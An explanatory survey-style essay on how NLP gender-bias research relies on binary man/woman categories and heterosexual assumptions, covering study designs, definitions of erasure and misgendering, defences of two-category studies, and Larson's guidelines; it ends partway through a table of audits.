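# Binary gender categories in language-technology research and the erasure of non-binary and sexual minority people

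## Gender bias studies and the two-category assumption

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software to analyse, understand and generate human language. Search engines, translation services, toxicity filters and chatbots depend on it. These systems learn from large amounts of human-written text and reproduce the prejudices in it. Gender bias is among the most studied of these prejudices. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) defines it as systematic, unequal treatment based on a person's gender. The survey reviewed 304 papers and found that most of the research distinguishes only two genders, male and female.

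The two-category assumption, usually called binary gender, is that gender consists of exactly two categories, man and woman. It leaves out non-binary people, whose gender identity is not exclusively man or woman. Critics add that it also tends to leave out sexual minorities (people who are not heterosexual, such as gay, lesbian, bisexual and asexual people). These omissions matter especially in gender bias studies because the purpose of those studies is to find out whom language technology treats unfairly.

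### How a gender bias study works

Association studies, one of three common designs, measure which words a system links with which gender. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) hid the word "man", "woman" or "person" in sentences from novels and had a language model list the five most likely words for the blank. In general fiction, the model replaced "woman" with a masculine term 16.8% of the time, but replaced "man" with a feminine term only 8.2% of the time. This difference fits an old observation that English treats the masculine as the default for people. Other association studies look at jobs, counting how often a model refers to a nurse as a woman or a plumber as a man.

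Accuracy comparisons check whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. One example comes from coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The surgeon phoned the patient because she had the results", a human reader easily sees that "she" is the surgeon. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, describe two studies from 2018 that tested software on similar puzzles about occupations. People solved them reliably, but the software mostly failed, typically by following the stereotype, which in this example would mean linking "she" to the patient. Comparing the error rates for "he" and "she" then gives a measure of bias. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, audited 176 papers and found that this kind of measure, which compares women's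 results with men's, was the most common.

In the swapping design, researchers give a system two versions of a text that differ only in their gendered words and check whether the output changes. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a narrator who has behaved badly asks a chatbot for its opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has diverted the money for their winter sugar. Half the prompts open with "I am a man" and half with "I am a woman". In conflicts between partners, the ten models tested put the whole blame on the male narrator more often than on the female one, by an average of 23 percentage points. The man always has a girlfriend and the woman always has a boyfriend, so every couple in the set is a man and a woman.

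These designs can include more than two gender categories. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) uses "non-binary person" as a marker alongside "man" and "woman". (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asks models to guess who wrote a piece of childlike prose and codes the answers as girl, boy or non-binary.

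Studies that use only two gender categories often do so for practical reasons. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the jobs that models give to women with official US employment figures, which count only men and women. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models store gender internally, gives two reasons for using only two categories: most related work does the same, and the models it examines rarely produce gender-neutral pronouns. It also acknowledges that this choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary identities. Erasure roughly means making a group less visible than it should be in a way that repeats an existing injustice.

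### Sex, gender, grammar and attraction

In everyday speech, people conflate several things that a study has to keep separate. The first three definitions below follow *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021), and the definition of grammatical gender follows Cao and Daumé.

| Term | What it refers to | A case where it parts from another |
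|---|---|---|
| Sex | The body: chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs | A man who uses "he" may have given birth |
| Gender identity | How someone experiences their own gender | A non-binary person may look to strangers like a conventional woman |
| Gender expression | Clothing, hair, mannerisms, makeup | A woman with a beard is still a woman |
| Grammatical gender | The class a noun belongs to, which sets the form of the words around it | German *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter; *Person* is feminine even when the person is a man |
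| Pronouns | The words others use in place of someone's name: he, she, they, or a newer form (a neopronoun) such as xe | Some men who perform drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it |
| Sexual orientation | Whom, if anyone, someone is attracted to | A transgender woman may be straight, lesbian, bisexual or asexual |

A transgender (or trans) person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth. Many trans people are men or women, so "trans" and "non-binary" are not synonyms.

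Pronouns cause the most trouble in language research because they are often the only visible clue to a person's gender in English text. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI. Sixteen used "they", five used "she", three used "he" and one used "xe"; six used more than one set. The sample was too small and too white to show how common each pronoun is among non-binary people in general, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the rule that "she" means a woman and "they" means a non-binary person.

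Words can also carry gender without referring to a particular person. "Mother" is feminine by its meaning, and linguists call this lexical gender. Readers sometimes infer gender that the text does not indicate. Cao and Daumé give the example "My cousin is a librarian", from which many English speakers will infer that the cousin is a woman, although neither the grammar nor the meaning of any word indicates this.

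### The folk model and the norms around it

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) gave the debate its standard description of what researchers assume when they leave gender undefined. Writing about human–computer interaction and software that guesses people's gender from photographs, Keyes argued that too much of this research treated gender as "binary, immutable and physiologically-discernible". On this view, which Keyes called the folk understanding of gender, there are two genders, nobody's gender changes, and the body shows which gender a person is. Cao and Daumé add an assumption that matters particularly for language: the two genders match gendered words perfectly, so that "she" reliably indicates a woman and therefore a female body.

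Devinney and colleagues reject the model point by point. Intersex people exist, so even sex does not divide neatly into two categories. Trans and non-binary people exist, and many cultures recognise more than two genders. In daily life, people do not judge one another's gender from physiology, which clothing mostly hides.

Cisnormativity is the assumption, part of the folk model of gender, that everyone's gender matches the sex recorded at birth. Devinney and colleagues found papers on gender bias that dismissed the sentence "he gave birth" as "meaningless", "nonsensical" or biologically inaccurate. The sentence is unusual, but trans men do give birth, and a method that excludes it as an error assumes that they don't.

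Cisnormativity, the assumption that people are cisgender (not trans), often accompanies binary gender categories, but either can occur alone, so fixing one doesn't guarantee fixing the other. A study with two categories can count trans men as men and trans women as women, and a study that adds a third category for non-binary people can still assume that everyone in the other two is cisgender.

Heteronormativity is the assumption that heterosexuality is the default or norm. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives a small example. When the chatbot Claude wrote about a nurse without further steering, it produced a woman in a heterosexual relationship, almost always named Sarah. Over 201 responses, the average score was 0.99 for a heterosexual relationship and zero for a same-sex one. Any single story of this kind is unobjectionable, but the responses as a whole leave out everyone else.

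That is a representational harm, one that comes from how a system depicts or omits a group. Researchers contrast it with allocative harm, in which people lose out on goods, services or opportunities. One error can cause both. Cao and Daumé imagine software that extracts work histories from résumés, including that of a candidate who has transitioned and changed his pronouns. If the software is built on the assumption that a person's pronouns never change, it may miss his earlier jobs. He then loses credit for experience, which is an allocative harm, and part of his past is missing from the record, which is a representational one. Misgendering, which means referring to or classifying someone as a gender that is not theirs, is usually a representational harm, but it can also have material results. Respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues worried that an insurer's software might reject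 a claim because the diagnosis and the patient's pronouns did not seem to match.

### Why a gender binary reaches sexual minorities

Many labels for sexual orientation depend on gender, as Hobbs (2025) points out in *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research*, so a study that ignores non-binary people may also treat gay men and lesbians badly. "Lesbian", for example, describes a woman attracted to women, so deciding whether the word applies means deciding the gender of the person and of those she is attracted to. An error about gender then becomes an error about orientation. If software classifies a trans woman as a man, it treats her relationship with another woman as heterosexual and misdescribes both partners. If one partner is non-binary, a system with two categories must either misgender that partner or leave the couple out, because it cannot record the gender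 it needs to classify the couple as "same gender" or "different gender". Some labels, such as "asexual" and "bisexual", can describe someone whatever their gender.

Few sentences state a person's sexual orientation, and readers often infer it from a pair of gendered words, as in "her wife". In *Queer NLP*, a survey of research on LGBTQIA+ people and language technology, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that pairs like this one are scarce in training data, and that the scarcity makes systems worse at coreference resolution and translation.

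A second line of argument comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, whose idea of the "heterosexual matrix" Devinney and colleagues summarise as a chain of inferences in which sex entails gender, and gender entails desire for the "opposite" category. Under this logic, someone with a female body must be a woman, and a woman must want men. The word "opposite" makes man and woman halves of a pair even before attraction is considered. Methods in bias research also commonly treat masculine and feminine as opposites, either swapping one for the other or placing them at two ends of a scale. Calado, in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that methods built on word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for a word's meaning) idealise the relation between genders as symmetrical, so that bias becomes zero-sum. Once researchers treat man and woman as counterparts, giving the man a girlfriend and the woman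 a boyfriend can seem merely consistent, as in the scenarios by Si and colleagues.

Binary gender categories tend to go with an assumption of heterosexuality, but they do not logically require it. Two categories are enough to describe a couple of two women, and a study that recognises five genders could still assume that every couple is heterosexual. Butler's matrix is a theory about culture and does not predict how any particular dataset will turn out. There is some evidence of the tendency in practice, though. In the nurse experiment, researchers also started the text with "his partner", which made the nurse a man. The score for a same-sex relationship rose from zero to 0.20, although "partner" does not indicate gender. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* interprets this as an implicit association between male nurses and same-sex relationships, in which a man in a stereotypically female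 job is seen as more likely to be gay. One model and one occupation are a thin basis for generalising, but the result is what Butler's matrix would lead one to expect.

Researchers sometimes confuse gender identity with sexual orientation. Hobbs cites a paper that gives "non-binary" as an example of a sexual orientation, and another that lists "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" under gender identity. Errors like these leave a reader unable to tell which group a reported bias affects.

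### The debate since 2017

Larson (2017) described the problem early in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* and proposed four guidelines for researchers. Keyes critiqued gender recognition in 2018. Cao and Daumé extended the discussion to coreference resolution in a paper that first circulated in 2019 and appeared at a conference in 2020. In 2021, Dev and colleagues asked non-binary people directly about harms from language technology. In an audit of gender bias papers published in 2022, Devinney and colleagues found that nearly all the papers used two gender categories. Hobbs carried out a similar audit of research on sexuality in 2025. In February 2026, Weber and colleagues surveyed the wider literature and concluded that many works still take a binary and cisnormative view. In June 2026, Liu, Goel and colleagues found existing definitions of erasure either too broad to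 measure or tied to a single setting, and proposed a structured definition in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*.

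## Deciding whether a two-category study erases anyone

Critics of binary gender in language research rarely set out their ethical argument step by step. Pieced together from their papers, it runs as follows:

1. The categories "man" and "woman" do not cover everyone.
2. The categories that researchers choose shape the tools that engineers build and the research that comes later.
3. Leaving non-binary people out of research repeats an existing pattern in which institutions fail to recognise them.
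4. Researchers could do otherwise at reasonable cost.
5. A study that leaves non-binary people out therefore needs a justification.

The argument only requires researchers to justify a two-category study, which they may well be able to do. It also relies on an unstated moral principle, that people should not add to an unjust pattern when they could easily avoid it. Few would reject that principle, so the dispute is mostly about the stated premises.

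The argument can be adapted to sexual minorities by changing premise 1 to "Not every couple is a man and a woman", and the rest needs little change. This version is easier to defend because same-gender couples exist on any theory of gender.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 concerns people such as the rapper Angel Haze, who identifies as neither a man nor a woman. Haze is the main example in *He/She/They/Ze* (2018) by the philosophers Dembroff and Wodak, who call non-binary people "genderqueer". Some of these people identify as men at some times and as women at others, some have a distinct gender, and some, like Haze, have none. Such people certainly exist, but whether their identity settles what gender they are can be disputed. Whether the premise holds for a given study therefore depends on what the researchers sort people by. Sorting by gender identity leaves no place for Haze, while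 sorting by sex does leave one but may fail to fit some intersex people.

Trans men and trans women fit the two categories in principle. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that they still face barriers to changing how bureaucracies and databases classify them. A study that takes its labels from those sources can misclassify them too.

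The best evidence for premise 2, that categories spread, comes from researchers' explanations of their own choices. One paper in the audit by Devinney and colleagues says of gender that "we follow the literature and address only binary gender". Another, by Dayanık and Padó, assumes two categories "to be compatible with existing datasets". The *GKnow* study also cited the habits of related work. Three examples cannot show how common this is, but they are direct testimony that earlier categories constrain later ones. The path from research to products is harder to document. *Beyond the binary* (2024), a review of research on gender in speech technology, warns that two-category work alienates minority genders from both the research and the models that engineers build. That worry is reasonable, but it does not trace a particular product's failure to a particular study.

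Dev and colleagues propose a longer chain of influence, which they call the cycle of non-binary erasure in text. Language software learns from text that mostly mentions men and women, and so reproduces that text's misgendering and erasure. People then treat the software's output as true. Writers influenced by it stereotype non-binary characters or leave them out, and other language models learn from it too. The new text makes the erasure worse, and the cycle starts again.

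The evidence is strongest for the step from text to software. In the word vectors that Dev and colleagues examined, "he" and "she" sat close to words with related meanings. The nearest neighbours of the neopronoun "xe" were acronyms, and those of "ze" were Polish words. The researchers link this to how rarely neopronouns occur in text. Those vectors are older technology, but Weber and colleagues report that large language models also misgender, stereotype and erase queer people, and that other systems built on these models pass on the same faults.

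The human half of the cycle is less certain. Dev and colleagues do not measure how many people treat the output of language software as truth, and the work they cite for its influence on authors dates from 2016, years before chatbots wrote prose for the public. They present the whole cycle as a hypothesis and do not measure one full turn of it. Some evidence points the other way. Studies that Weber and colleagues surveyed found that gender-neutral words such as "partner" and "folks" had become steadily more common on Twitter and Reddit, and that many derogatory words for queer people had become rarer on Twitter. Premise 2 does not require the full cycle, only the evidence that researchers copy one another's categories.

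Premise 3, about an existing pattern of non-recognition, distinguishes this omission from the many that nobody objects to. A study of handedness that drops ambidextrous people also leaves out a group, but ambidextrous people do not have to choose a hand to get an identity card, whereas non-binary people often have to choose a gender. In *Counting the Countless*, Keyes (2019) describes what can happen when a trans person asks a phone company to change the name and gender on an account. The company asks for matching identity papers, the government asks for proof that the person is trans, and the doctor who could provide it asks for particular symptoms. Dean Spade, who writes on trans people and the law, calls this kind of treatment administrative violence. In a milder example from journalism, Dembroff and Wodak note that the Associated Press Stylebook did not accept "they" for people who are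 neither male nor female until 2017, and then only in limited cases.

A table with two columns differs from the refusal of an identity card, but both require people to fit one of two categories or be left out. Anderson (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a commentary that shares only its title with the speech review, cites four studies to support the claim that either-or thinking about sex and gender drives prejudice against gender-diverse people and sexual minorities. This evidence is indirectly relevant to two-category research at best, since readers would first have to pick up that way of thinking from the paper.

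Premise 4, about reasonable cost, is true of some remedies and doubtful for others. Clearer wording takes little effort. *Beyond the binary* recommends saying whether a study concerns sex, gender or perceived gender, and adding explicit options outside the binary when building a new dataset, although any fixed list will still leave someone out. Missing data can be much harder to fix. A researcher who compares a chatbot's output with government employment figures cannot add a third category if the government never collected data on it. Authors therefore often have a good reason for leaving out a group, but they have little excuse for a misleading title.

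### A definition of erasure in six parts

An omission can need justification without being erasure, which is a more serious charge. Liu and colleagues set out six things that anyone making the charge has to specify. They define erasure as the *de-emphasis* of a *target* in an *object of analysis* that ought to reflect some *base knowledge*. They detect it by comparing the object with an *alternative* that does less to reproduce a set of *background conditions*.

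One of their examples is software that extracts personal information from documents and has only two gender labels. They use it only to explain the alternative, but the other parts are easy to fill in. Suppose the software reads a biography that says its subject, Alex, is non-binary, and it labels Alex a woman.

The target is whoever or whatever is erased, here Alex's gender and, more broadly, non-binary gender. The object of analysis is where one looks for the erasure, here the label. Background conditions are existing patterns that people should not repeat, such as official forms with two boxes. They make the judgement partly a moral one, and without them a wrong label would be an ordinary error.

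Base knowledge is the information that the label should reflect, which here is what the biography says about Alex. The alternative is a better output that still fits this information, in this case "non-binary". The software cannot produce that label, but Liu and colleagues do not accept this as a defence, because they allow a comparison with any output one can imagine, even one the system could not realistically produce. De-emphasis is the difference between the two outputs, which here is that the software has replaced Alex's gender with a wrong one.

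If the biography did not mention Alex's gender, "non-binary" would also be a guess, and "not stated" would be the better alternative.

Erasure can take the form of false information as well as silence. In 2013 the British diver Tom Daley announced that he was in a relationship with a man and added that he still fancied girls. Most newspapers covering the announcement called him gay. Liu and colleagues give this as an example, because the label hid the attraction to women that Daley had just described. A language model that summarised his statement by calling him gay would repeat the error.

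Liu and colleagues reviewed nine NLP papers on erasure and frequently had to infer what better outcome the authors had in mind. One of the papers, on "geographic erasure", measured how likely a model was to complete a phrase such as "I am from" with each country's name, and compared the result with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why population share should be the standard. The same question arises with gender. One could want a model to mention non-binary people in proportion to their share of the population, or one could want a test to include them however few they are, because the point is to find out whether the software works for them. The second standard suits bias studies better, since software can fail a small group as badly as a large one.

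Liu and colleagues analysed only the output and behaviour of systems, though they acknowledge that design decisions can erase people too. They did not apply their definition to research papers, so the table goes beyond their work by applying it to two imaginary papers.

| Part of the definition | A paper that compares "he" with "she" and calls the result "gender bias" | A paper that announces a comparison of women and men |
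|---|---|---|
| Target | Non-binary people | Non-binary people |
| Object of analysis | The paper's title, claims and results | The paper's title, claims and results |
| Background conditions | The habit of treating man and woman as the whole of gender | The habit of treating man and woman as the whole of gender |
| Base knowledge | How the system treats people of any gender, since "gender bias" covers them all | How the system treats women and men |
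| Alternative | A test with more pronouns, or the same test with a narrower title | Little to improve within the announced topic |
| De-emphasis | Readers cannot tell that the results leave anyone out | None, as long as the authors keep to their topic |

The "gender bias" paper fits the definition of erasure and the "women and men" paper does not, even if their experiments are identical, because the base knowledge depends on what the authors say they will cover. The most accurate title for the first experiment would mention the pronouns, because some non-binary people use "he" or "she" and so are not clearly outside the experiment. Similarly, a paper about how chatbots judge "partners" claims to cover all couples, but it does not if every couple in it is a man and a woman.

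A paper whose title says it compares women and men can still erase people. Its authors might delete every sentence with a singular "they" as noise, refer to "both genders", or count trans women as men. And if every author limited the title to women and men and nobody studied anyone else, each paper would pass the test while the literature as a whole left non-binary people out, so the literature should then be assessed as a whole.

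### Four wrongs that critics run together

The word "erasure" often does duty for several wrongs at once, and they call for different remedies.

Misgendering wrongs a particular person. Dembroff and Wodak begin with Catherine McGregor, a trans woman and senior Australian military officer whom the politician Mark Latham publicly called "he" in 2015. They give four reasons why this was wrong. It expressed disrespect for McGregor's identity. It implied that others could deny her things open to women, from changing rooms to scholarships. It made her conduct harder to understand, because people interpret one another's behaviour partly through the norms for their gender. And it strengthened the ways of thinking that cause the other three problems. Dembroff and Wodak argue that enough of this reasoning applies to calling Haze "he" or "she" to make that wrong too. The implication about resources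 is slightly different, since few clubs or facilities exist specifically for genderqueer people. It is that nobody needs to create any.

A bias study can misgender people if its data describe real individuals, for instance when researchers guess authors' genders from their first names, and those authors may never find out. *What is the wrong of misgendering?*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, separates the distress that misgendering causes from treating someone as having a gender, which means applying the norms of a gender role to them. A label hidden in a dataset causes no distress and subjects the person to hardly any norms until someone uses it to make a decision about them. A study built on invented sentences has nobody to misgender in this sense.

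Kapusta (2016), in *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability*, uses a broader sense of misgendering, arguing that a definition can misgender people. On this view, a definition of "woman" that excludes trans women wrongs them as a class, whether or not anyone applies it to a named person. Kapusta would therefore object to a study in which "women" means "people recorded as female at birth", even if all its sentences were invented.

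Denying that a group exists is different, because it is a false claim. An author who writes "both genders" implies that there are only two. Dev and colleagues give the example of Genderify, a service that claimed to identify people's gender from a name, email address or username and offered only two answers. Not mentioning a group does not deny that it exists, although readers may take it that way.

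Hiding a group's needs does practical damage. A test that uses only "he" and "she" cannot reveal that software fails on "xe", because a system could treat "he" and "she" identically and still be unable to follow a sentence about someone who uses "xe". As Dev and colleagues explain, most research on bias between men and women has looked at occupations and adjectives. Non-binary people face further problems, including pronouns that the software never properly learned. Liu and colleagues class worse performance for one group as a quality-of-service harm, which they keep separate from erasure although the two often occur together. The quality-of-service harm depends least on anyone's theory of gender, because software that cannot process a user's pronoun fails that user whatever genders there are.

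Kapusta describes a less obvious way to hide a group's experience, drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice. This happens when society fails to understand an important part of people's lives because they had no share in shaping the concepts that describe it. Kapusta argues that trans women suffer this injustice when others persistently classify them as men under definitions that trans women had no part in making. A similar complaint can be made about NLP research, since Weber and colleagues found that even papers about queer people and language technology rarely involve queer people.

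Lending authority to a false picture is the most diffuse of the four wrongs. It resembles Dembroff and Wodak's last reason against misgendering, that misgendering reinforces harmful ways of thinking. *Discursive Harms*, an essay in the magazine Real Life, similarly argues that well-intentioned data science can reinforce unjust ideas about whose bodies matter. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate* extends the worry to labels that nobody applies to a real person, which would include those in invented test sentences. The claim is plausible, but it is hard to say how much any one dataset affects what people believe about gender.

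Separating these wrongs makes it easier to see what each fix achieves. Replacing "gender" with "women and men" in a study's title corrects a false picture but provides no information about the pronoun "xe". Adding "xe" to the test may expose an unmet need, but it doesn't help an author whose gender the researchers guessed wrongly from a first name.

### Defences of the two-category study

Every study leaves out most of what it could have covered. A paper on women and men need not deny that non-binary people exist, just as a paper on French does not deny that German exists. Dayanık and Padó defended themselves in advance on similar grounds, writing that their choice "should not be understood as a rejection of non-binary gender". Devinney and colleagues replied that it was a clear rejection. Their reply goes too far, because using an old dataset neglects non-binary people without asserting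 that its categories are complete.

The analogy with French is imperfect because readers already know that other languages exist, whereas many people believe that men and women are the only genders. Readers can therefore easily misunderstand an author's silence about other genders. A narrow scope also does nothing to reveal the hidden needs of non-binary people. Even if an author sincerely affirms that they exist, nobody learns how the software treats them.

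Feminism offers another defence of two-category studies. *Much Ado About Gender* (2025) observes that feminist theories of gender as a social system usually count two genders, man and woman, defined in opposition to each other and ranked one above the other. If the injustice is that men as a group stand above women as a group, detecting it requires comparing men with women. Adding a third group with only a handful of members could obscure a result that matters to half the population.

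This is a good reason to compare women with men, and critics of binary gender need not oppose it. But it does not justify calling the result "gender bias" without qualification. A theory of a two-rank social hierarchy is also compatible with the existence of people who belong to neither rank and may suffer as a result.

Researchers who want to be more inclusive sometimes make matters worse with a compromise. *Gender Inclusive Methods in Studies of STEM Practitioners* (2023), which examines surveys of people in science and engineering, criticises studies of "women and nonbinary people" for treating non-binary people as a kind of woman. It also objects to "female-identifying", which wrongly implies that trans women identify as women without being women. Comparing only women and men, and saying so, is better than merging women and non-binary people into a group whose results describe neither.

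The most fundamental defence of a two-category study is that sex has two categories, so a binary is accurate. In *How Many Sexes?*, the philosopher Byrne (2025) concludes that there are two. In an earlier statement of his argument, quoted by Valero (2023), he reasons that females produce large reproductive cells (gametes), males produce small ones, and no species has a third, intermediate size. In *Why There Are Exactly Two Sexes*, Wright (2025) defines a male as an organism whose biological function is to produce sperm and a female as one whose function is to produce ova, so a person who produces neither is not automatically a counterexample. If "man" and "woman" are just the names for adults of the two sexes, a two-category study leaves nobody out.

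Earp, Carpenter and Porsdam Mann (2026), in *On Whether Sex Is Binary*, accept that there are two kinds of gamete and that "sex" can refer to the two body plans organised around them. They argue that the word can also legitimately refer to how actual people's bodies differ. They imagine a factory designed to make pink and blue toys that also regularly produces some lavender ones because the dyes vary. The design has two colours, but someone who asks what colours the factory produces should be told about lavender. Similarly, a doctor who asks an intersex patient "What sex are you?" needs to know about the patient's body, not an idealised plan.

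Someone who holds that there are two sexes can reply that how to define sex is a separate question from how many options a form should offer. Earp and colleagues accept that this reply captures one meaning of "sex" but deny that it is the only one. They also caution critics of the binary that intersex people do not generally regard themselves as a third sex, and that people arguing about gender often use them as a means to an end.

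A language researcher can avoid much of this dispute about the number of sexes, because NLP data contain names, pronouns and words like "mother". The word "she" in a novel or a tweet is evidence of how someone refers to a person, and only indirectly of that person's body.

Byrne's own position also offers only limited support for binary gender studies. He says there are two genders if "gender" means sex. On nearly every other definition he finds counting them problematic, and he concludes that science would be better off without the word. A researcher who follows Byrne should therefore hesitate to call a two-category study a study of gender. They would have to say "sex" and show that the data record it.

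Byrne calls gender identity a dubiously coherent notion, which creates a difficulty for critics who rely on it entirely. Dembroff and Wodak disagree with him, arguing that misgendering is wrong because of its social and psychological effects, so McGregor's chromosomes have no bearing on whether Latham wronged her. Philosophers have not settled this disagreement, but a designer of bias studies does not have to, because the case for testing whether software can handle "xe" does not depend on who is right.

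The last defence is that one two-category paper among hundreds makes no detectable difference. If the pattern as a whole does the harm, removing one paper would leave the harm unchanged.

Dembroff and Wodak argue that misgendering someone under one's breath is much less bad than doing it in print, but still bad, because private habits affect how people speak in public. Kapusta cites research on microaggressions, small and sometimes unintended slights that can have a powerful effect on people's health. Both points concern insults, and a results table is not obviously an insult to anyone.

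A stronger reply is that papers differ in their influence. A one-off case study may well do negligible harm. But researchers who reuse a dataset adopt its categories, as Dayanık and Padó did when they kept to two genders for compatibility. Someone building a benchmark should therefore justify its categories more fully than someone running a small experiment. Both can give their papers accurate titles, since this takes only a few words.

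### Why more categories may not help

Other critics of binary gender research agree that classification harms trans and non-binary people, but doubt that adding more categories would solve the problem.

In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) argues that inclusion can protect the institutions that caused a problem. In 2014 Facebook expanded its gender options from two to 56. The dating app Tinder added options after reports that other users were harassing trans people and targeting them for exclusion. Hoffmann grants that such controls can reduce harm to individuals, but the companies still decide who is recognized and on what terms. They also gain more detailed data and good publicity, while users become responsible for managing their own safety. Whether a company should collect the data at all is no longer discussed.

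*This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (2021), a paper about devices that estimate body composition with a calculation that depends on the user's sex, turns the point into a practical test. It concludes that adding a third, neutral option to the menu is appropriate only if the underlying calculation changes too. It cites Facebook as a cautionary example because the company added gender options to users' profiles while its advertising system continued to use male and female. A bias study would fail the same test if it added a row for non-binary people and then left that row out of the analysis.

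Keyes goes further and questions counting itself. Even when a survey lets people describe their gender in an open text box, someone analysing the answers statistically still has to decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together, and whether to group trans women with other women. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate* raises a related problem with residual categories, which group genderqueer, non-binary and gender non-conforming people together as if they were all alike.

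Keyes argues that reforming such systems mostly makes them better at controlling people. When researchers found that face-analysis software made more mistakes on dark-skinned women, they recommended more diverse training data. Keyes objects that software that guesses gender from faces is dangerous to trans people however accurate it becomes, and that better facial recognition of Black people chiefly helps the police. Keyes advises readers to refuse to take part in such systems whenever they can, and calls for a "radical data science" that would give people control over their own data, but admits to not yet knowing how to achieve it. Weber and colleagues make a milder demand, asking the NLP field to let people opt out of its systems.

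These criticisms are strongest when researchers guess the genders of real people, who never agreed to it and cannot correct the result. In such studies, leaving people unclassified may be better than classifying them into more groups. The criticisms are weaker against a test made of invented sentences, which collects nobody's data and gives no authority new power over anyone. Refusing to run such a test also has a downside, because if nobody tests whether software can process "xe", the people who use the pronoun will discover the failures themselves.

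There is also some historical evidence that changing a classification can do more than legitimise it. Kapusta recalls that psychiatrists once listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in their diagnostic manual, and removed it after gay people organised against the label. Trans people and their organisations later helped to get "gender identity disorder" replaced with "gender dysphoria", which had new criteria. In both cases the people being labelled challenged the experts who had defined the label, which is rather different from a company adding options to a menu. Keyes would probably not consider the second case much of a victory, since the trans customer of the phone company still needs a doctor's letter.

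## Defining gender and sexual orientation before measuring them

Researchers who measure gender bias first have to decide what "gender" refers to. The word can mean someone's body, their legal status, how they see themselves or how strangers see them. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), a study of first names and academic citations, points out that researchers easily confuse these. Much of the evidence of inequality between men and women in science comes from software that infers gender from first names. The software has been useful, but it sorts names into male and female, which are categories of sex, and researchers then report the results as gender.

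Researchers need to make a similar decision about sexual orientation. Hobbs notes that the idea of sexuality as an identity, rather than a way of behaving, only became popular in the early 20th century. A study could ask what people call themselves, whom they are attracted to or whom they have had relationships with, and one person's answers might not match. Some people also distinguish romantic from sexual attraction.

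### Larson's four guidelines

In 2017 Larson proposed four guidelines for using gender as a variable in language research:

1. Make explicit the theory of gender behind the research question.
2. Avoid using gender unless the question requires it.
3. Explain how the study assigns people or texts to gender categories.
4. Respect the difficulties that people may have when a form asks for their gender.

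Larson does not endorse a single theory of gender, because the choice depends on the research question. The folk model can suit a study of how participants think about gender. A study of how trans communities use language to resist that model would do better with a theory like Butler's, in which gender consists of behaviour that follows and reinforces social norms. Another option is a questionnaire such as the 1974 Bem Sex Role Inventory, which counts self-reliance as masculine and sympathy as feminine. A company could use the scores to market a product to independent, athletic people of any gender. But stereotypes go out of date, and a 1997 meta-analysis found that women's masculinity scores on the Bem questionnaire had risen steadily over 15 years.

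To meet the first guideline, authors need only quote a definition from earlier research or say in their own words what "gender" measures in their study. Without either, readers cannot judge the results and other researchers cannot properly repeat the work.

The second guideline is that researchers should not ask about gender unless they need it, because it takes so much care to handle well. The guideline is aimed at a habit that Larson sums up as "I wonder if the women responded differently than the men." A reviewer of Larson's paper objected that this might discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that gender is necessary for such checks, so the other three guidelines fully apply to them.

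Many bias papers use gender because it is convenient, which does not make it necessary in Larson's sense. In the first round of their audit, Devinney and colleagues found that 77 of 126 papers were specifically about gender bias. The other 49 used gender as an example, often to demonstrate a general technique. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found researchers who said they had picked gender because large datasets with gender labels already existed. Binary gender is also an easy test, because a technique that works on two categories may fail on religion or nationality, which have many.

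The third guideline is about transparency. In one study that Larson discusses, researchers found Twitter users through accounts linked to sororities, fraternities and men's or women's hygiene products. They used those links to label the users' genders, then trained software to predict the labels from the users' tweets. Bamman and colleagues had compared this sort of reasoning to a "house of mirrors", since a study that starts with two categories can only find evidence of two. Larson wants researchers to publish their labelling instructions, any code, and how often two people applying the instructions agreed. Where possible, participants should state their own gender.

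In Larson's own research, participants typed their gender into an open text box and gave eight different answers. Larson grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as "Gender F", and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as "Gender M". The unfamiliar names are a reminder that the researcher made the groups. The result was still binary, as Larson admits, but anyone who objects can see exactly how Larson grouped the answers.

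Larson has no perfect solution for the fourth guideline. A form with two options leaves some people without an answer, and adding "other" may insult them. A very long list of options may alert participants that the study is about gender and so change how they respond.

Peer reviewers can enforce the guidelines, and Larson suggests that a few extra sentences or a supplement would usually be enough to meet them. According to Devinney and colleagues, the organisers of a 2020 workshop on gender bias in NLP went further by requiring every submission to state which harms it concerned and who suffered them, and by having reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assess the statements.

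### How often researchers define their categories

Five audits examined what researchers do in practice. The audits differ in how papers were chosen and slightly in the questions asked, so the percentages below are not directly comparable.

| Audit | Papers | Never defined the concept | Used a narrow set of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé | About 150 NLP papers that mention "gender", chosen at random | Not counted | About 93% of the 84 papers on social gender treated it as binary |
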